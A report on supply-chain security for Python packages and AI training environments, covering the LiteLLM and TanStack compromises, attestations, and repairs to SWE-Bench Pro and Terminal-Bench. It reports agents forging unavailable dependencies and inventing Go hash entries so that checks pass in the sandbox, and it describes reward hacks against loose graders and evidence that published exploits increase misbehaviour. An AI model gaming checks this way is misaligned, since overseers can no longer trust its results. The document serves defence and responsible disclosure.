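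PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, has supported signatures called attestations since November 2024. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) defines the standard for them. PyPI's *Introduction* explains that an attestation ties a file's hash to an identity, such as a specific automated workflow in a GitHub repository. The basic kind shows that an authorised publisher uploaded the file and that nobody has changed it since the build. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* adds that users can also notice when a project's releases start coming from a different publisher. PyPI (2024) reports that projects get attestations by default if they publish from GitHub with the standard tool and use Trusted Publishing, which replaces permanent upload keys with short-lived ones.

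A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records the packages and versions inside a piece of software. When a package turns out to be dangerous, an operator can use these lists to quickly find every machine that has it, but the lists don't show whether a package is safe.

Vulnerability scans compare software components with databases of known flaws, while malware scans look for signs of hostile code. A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing it was built to detect.

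Scorecards rate how a project is maintained. The best known, from the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically checks a code repository for things like whether maintainers review changes, pin dependencies and avoid dangerous workflow settings. Projects with good scores are less likely to have accidents, but you can't infer from the score that a particular release is safe.

Public identifiers, such as CVE numbers, give each known flaw a single name and a list of affected versions, so scanners can warn everyone who has an affected version. These identifiers often follow coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and waits for a fix before publishing.

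### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI. These versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to an outside server. According to PyPI's incident report of 2 April, users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

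LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' account, reports an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, because 40 minutes would mean nearly 3,000 downloads a minute of the malicious versions alone, compared with the library's usual total of about 1,700 a minute.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a container scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to upload directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Scanners are also third-party code and often run where valuable keys are accessible, so they need pinning and narrow permissions.

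Pinning would have protected most users. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its dependencies were pinned. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. But a pin protects only those who set it before the attack. Anyone who updated a lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware with a valid hash.

For this reason, PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions, since neither stayed available for three hours. A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. In this case, 13 users reported the malware, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

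Provenance could have given a clear warning, but LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. If it had already been publishing with attestations, uploads made outside its usual workflow would have stood out. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that lock files in Python's newer standard format can record attestation data, so users could notice when that data changes. Comparing the uploaded files with the source code would also have exposed the attack, and LiteLLM later checked its earlier releases that way.

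Vulnerability databases could help only after the LiteLLM attack. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, now has a machine-readable record of it, and GitLab lists the affected versions, the last clean version and the type of flaw. With component lists, operators could have looked up who had the bad versions. Instead, LiteLLM had to publish scripts that searched an organisation's build logs for those versions.

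Agent environments are exposed to this kind of attack in two ways. LiteLLM warns that agent frameworks may automatically install its library as an unpinned dependency. Environments with a model judge also need a key for a model service, which is the type of secret the malware collected.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

Another attack, in May 2026, showed the limits of provenance. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a web development project, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages. One was Mistral AI's Python library. OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026) reports that the infected version stole credentials and tried to infect every package it could reach.

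The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. These attestations were accurate because the attackers had run their code inside the project's real release process, so a user who accepted only packages from the expected builder would still have installed the malware. SLSA (2026) explains that the signatures met level 2 but that the build service lacked the level 3 isolation that would have prevented the attack.

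Other checks could have helped. The attack began with an unsafe workflow setting, which is outside SLSA's scope, but a scorecard checks for this kind of problem. The workflow runs that published the malware ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught it within minutes. Another option is independent rebuilding, where someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, any difference between the results is a warning.

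### One environment, part by part

An environment from a registry contains several kinds of material, and a lock file for its Python packages covers only some of them.

| Part | What to fix and check | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's own package | Exact version and hash; signed provenance if available | The author's mistakes |
| Dependencies | Lock file with hashes; an exact commit for anything from Git; malware and vulnerability scans | Software that a setup script or the agent installs later |
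| Container image | The image's hash instead of a name such as "latest"; a signature; a component list | Stray files, such as old project history |
| Dataset | A fixed revision and a hash for each task's files | Wrong answers and weak tests |
| Code fetched at run time | A fixed commit or hash, or a copy stored in the image | Live websites and services |

Even the first row can be hard to complete. The PyPI page for rlenv-audit, the tool for auditing environments, lists hashes for its two files but shows that the author did not use Trusted Publishing. A user can confirm that the download is unaltered but has no Trusted Publishing record to trace it to a source repository.

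According to Hugging Face's documentation, OpenEnv's validate command checks that a lock file exists. On the Environments Hub, pinning an environment's version does not pin a Git dependency that the environment lists without a commit.

Scanners can flag code that a build downloads, but their warnings need interpretation. In March 2026, Snyk (2026) gave OpenEnv's release instructions for coding agents a medium-risk warning, partly because the builds install code directly from OpenEnv's GitHub repository. The warning is not evidence of harm, since this practice is common and the repository is OpenEnv's own. However, anyone who took over the repository might be able to change what those builds install.

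Run-time downloads are the hardest to control. SWE-Bench Pro V2, a recently repaired benchmark, still has 32 tasks that download material during grading, so its harness allows network access at that stage.

Agents can also defeat these checks from inside the sandbox. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents forged dependencies they could not download and, in some cases, also invented entries in the file where the programming language Go keeps its expected hashes. The forgeries passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed when the researchers applied the submitted patch in a clean container. Hash checks are therefore useful only if the agent cannot edit the expected hashes.

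### Where the parallel fails

Most supply-chain methods check for differences between what the author made and what the user received, or for code written to do harm. A loose grader involves neither, because its author published it in good faith and every user has received it intact.

An environment can have SLSA level 3 provenance, matching hashes, a complete component list and clean scans, yet still be flawed. Its grader could pass any answer that contains the right word, and its sandbox could have an open internet connection. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality, and a vulnerability scanner wouldn't find the weak grader because no database lists it.

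Pinning can make such a flaw last longer, because the user keeps the faulty grader until someone changes the pin. Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the cooldown when a new version fixes a known vulnerability. They can't do this for a repaired grader unless somebody has registered the original flaw in a machine-readable form.

Supply-chain tools could make audits more useful. PyPI's attestation system is designed to let outside auditors, as well as a package's maintainers, sign statements about the package. SLSA describes a signed summary in which a trusted party combines the results of several checks so that users need not repeat them. An environment auditor could sign a statement recording which files, image and harness the audit covered, so that later users could confirm that the audit applies to their copy. The signature would prove who made the statement,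 but not that the audit was done well. No environment registry appears to offer this yet.

### Two repaired benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench show how much work a repair can take, and how much it can leave behind.

SWE-Bench Pro's public set had 731 coding tasks. For version 2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of them and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours on the work, and AI agents helped find the problems. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the new text alone. On all 642 remaining tasks, the reference solution now passes and an empty submission fails.

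Most of these repairs helped correct solutions pass. Of the 480 tasks, 403 had faults that could make a correct solution fail, such as a requirement that appeared only in the tests or a grading setup that crashed. Only 34 had tests that were too weak. The engineers discarded 33 of those and repaired one, because their policy was not to write new tests.

That policy kept the benchmark's original tests stable, but it left in place any weak test that nobody had noticed. Rajan later attacked 100 tasks from version 2 and found hacks for 23 of them. Another 35 had a passing patch that the audit could not classify as right or wrong.

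Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and exploit testing before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks as Software* how they combined those reports with records of earlier runs and an audit by AI agents. This led to revisions of 28 tasks, about 30% of the benchmark, in version 2.1.

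Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken after release because an outside package, service or website had changed. The team removed these dependencies where it could and pinned the rest, so pinning also helps keep tasks solvable. Rebuilding a task and rerunning its reference solution is an inexpensive way to check for this kind of damage, and it proved more dependable than asking models. When lower-cost models reviewed the same tasks separately, they agreed poorly about which had broken this way, with kappa scores between 0.21 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

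Some of the repairs users proposed only removed the symptom, for example by making a text match less strict. This would let the failing solution pass but could also let wrong ones through. The team therefore lets agents propose repairs but leaves the decision to a maintainer.

Rajan replayed 142 passing attempts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard and judged four of them, across two tasks, to be wrong. Version 2.1 had not fixed the graders that accepted those four attempts.

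The repairs still helped. Pass rates on five Terminal-Bench tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, mainly because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. But both projects spent most of their effort on faults that make honest work fail. These are easier to notice because people investigate when a capable agent fails, while a wrong solution that passes looks like a success.

### How copies go stale

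A corrected task reaches a trainer only after several people have acted. The benchmark's maintainers publish the fix, and anyone who has packaged the benchmark for a registry must notice it and upload a new version. The trainer then has to update the pinned version and rebuild the container image.

OpenEnv's import command copies an environment's source code into a new package, so later corrections to the original do not change the copy. The command also skips version-control data such as Git history. This is good for security, because old history can contain answers, but it removes a simple way to tell which version was copied.

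Scanners may also miss such copies. Many identify software by its package name and version, and copied source code may not appear under its original name. A component list could then include the new wrapper and its declared dependencies but omit the environment inside it.

The importer also copies the original's dependency requirements. If these allow a range of versions, the new package may install different versions from the ones its author tested. An imported environment can therefore have both an outdated grader and new dependencies.

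Old copies are not always easy to recognize. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 both contain 89 tasks, so a package advertised as "89 Terminal-Bench tasks" could contain either version. Some agents' scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points between the two.

Some benchmarks also have competing repairs. The AI developer Z.ai published a "Verified" copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with corrected instructions for 11 tasks, before the official version 2.1 came out. Another team released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks, at about the same time as SWE-Bench Pro V2. A trainer can now choose between three versions of SWE-Bench Pro with different repairs, and the benchmark's name alone doesn't show which version a dataset came from.

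Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a hash for every task and a public record of each change. The owner of a copy could then compare its tasks with the official list and replace the outdated ones. This would work well for exact copies but less well for converted ones, because converting a task to a new format can change its files, and therefore its hash, even if the grader stays the same. A converted package would also need to record the original version and hashes.

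### Reporting flaws in environments

A user reported the history leak in SWE-bench in 2025. Dan and colleagues cite reports of the same problem in SWE-Bench Pro from 2025 and again from 2026, and they removed the history from its images while preparing version 2. News of a flaw can spread slowly, and anyone who followed only one benchmark's reports could have missed the warning in the other's.

The system for handling malicious packages is much better. PyPI has a button for reporting malware, and enough reports from trusted users can trigger an automatic quarantine. This happened to telnyx, another package compromised in the wave of attacks that hit LiteLLM. Databases then give the case an identifier, and scanners warn anyone who still has the affected version.

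People who find a flaw in an environment usually report it to that environment's maintainers or publish a paper. Rajan sent the maintainers of the DeepSWE benchmark a separate proposed change for each of nine hackable tasks, with a test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. This is about as useful as a report can be, but it reaches only the original project, and nobody automatically tells the owners of copies.

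Existing vulnerability databases are a poor fit for many of these flaws. A sandbox escape is a security problem, but a loose grader doesn't let an outsider break into anything. Prime Intellect disclosed its August 2026 network finding to the affected software projects and several evaluators before publishing, but says that reward hacks are not classic security vulnerabilities. The company writes that these hacks are now known mostly to people who happen to see agents using them. It calls for "a broad exchange within the community" but doesn't propose a particular format or organisation.

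There doesn't appear to be a public identifier system for environment flaws, or a detailed proposal for one. The nearest suggestion is the change record that Buchanan and colleagues recommend, which would cover one benchmark at a time. Like the LiteLLM entry, a shared record would need to list at least the affected versions, a safe version and the type of flaw. For environments, it would also have to name the affected tasks, since quarantining a whole package of thousands of tasks because of a few weak graders would rarely make sense. It would have to name the harness too, since the same task can be sound under one harness and hackable under another.

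### Whether publishing flaws teaches models to use them

Developers train models on text from the web, so a public description of a hack could eventually teach a model to use it. Two studies provide some evidence for this. In Zeng and colleagues' study, published exploit patterns made Claude Opus 5 more successful at attacking the original Terminal-Bench tasks. Invented documents about reward hacks increased misbehaviour in two of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained.

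Keeping flaws secret also has drawbacks. Models have discovered hacks in training without anyone describing them, and a trainer who has never heard of a flaw is unlikely to look for it. Dan and colleagues published the exploits they saw so that people who run benchmarks could defend against them, and released the countermeasures at the same time.

Fixing an environment before publishing its flaws reduces the risk considerably. After Zeng and colleagues separated the grader from the agent, the published patterns no longer seemed to help Opus 5. But when an environment is shared, fixing the original leaves outdated copies vulnerable to the published hack.

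A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected versions, the type of flaw and the repair immediately, but hold back working exploits until the owners of known copies have had time to update. Trainers could also keep exploit records out of their training data, unless they are training a model to detect hacks. Neither step would fully protect an old copy, because a capable model or person can often work out the flaw from the repair.
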